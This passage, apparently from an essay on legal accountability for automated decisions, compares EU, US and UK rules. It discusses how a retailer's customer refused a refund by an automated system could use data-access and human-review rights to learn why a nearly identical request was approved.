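| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No | Not for the customer | Not necessarily |
| US Regulation B | No, only credit | No | Often the application data, but perhaps not the system's state |
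| UK guidance | Yes, as advice | Yes, as good practice | It requires no records |

In the EU, B's customer should first ask for a copy of their data and an explanation under Article 15. The copy should include the original message, the refund history and any stored summary of an earlier chat. The customer could also ask whether the system used anything besides their own details, such as past decisions about other people. Otherwise, the retailer might describe only the earlier refund and consider the request answered.

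If Article 22 applies and the retailer relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can also ask for a person to reconsider the refusal. This may matter more to most people than an explanation, since they want the money. But if the retailer then pays B, the investigation will probably end, because the retailer has little reason to find out why the system refused.

None of these rules requires the retailer to tell B's customer that it approved a nearly identical request. A supervisory authority could find A by searching the retailer's records for close matches, if the retailer had kept full records of its approvals. But a single complaint about headphones that mentions no other customer gives the authority little reason to search.

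Customers could also find one another, as the Apple Card spouses did. A consumer group might collect refund decisions from volunteers and look for pairs like A and B. If A's customer agreed to share their record, most of the privacy problem would disappear. The retailer could ask A's customer to agree, but these rules don't require it to ask.
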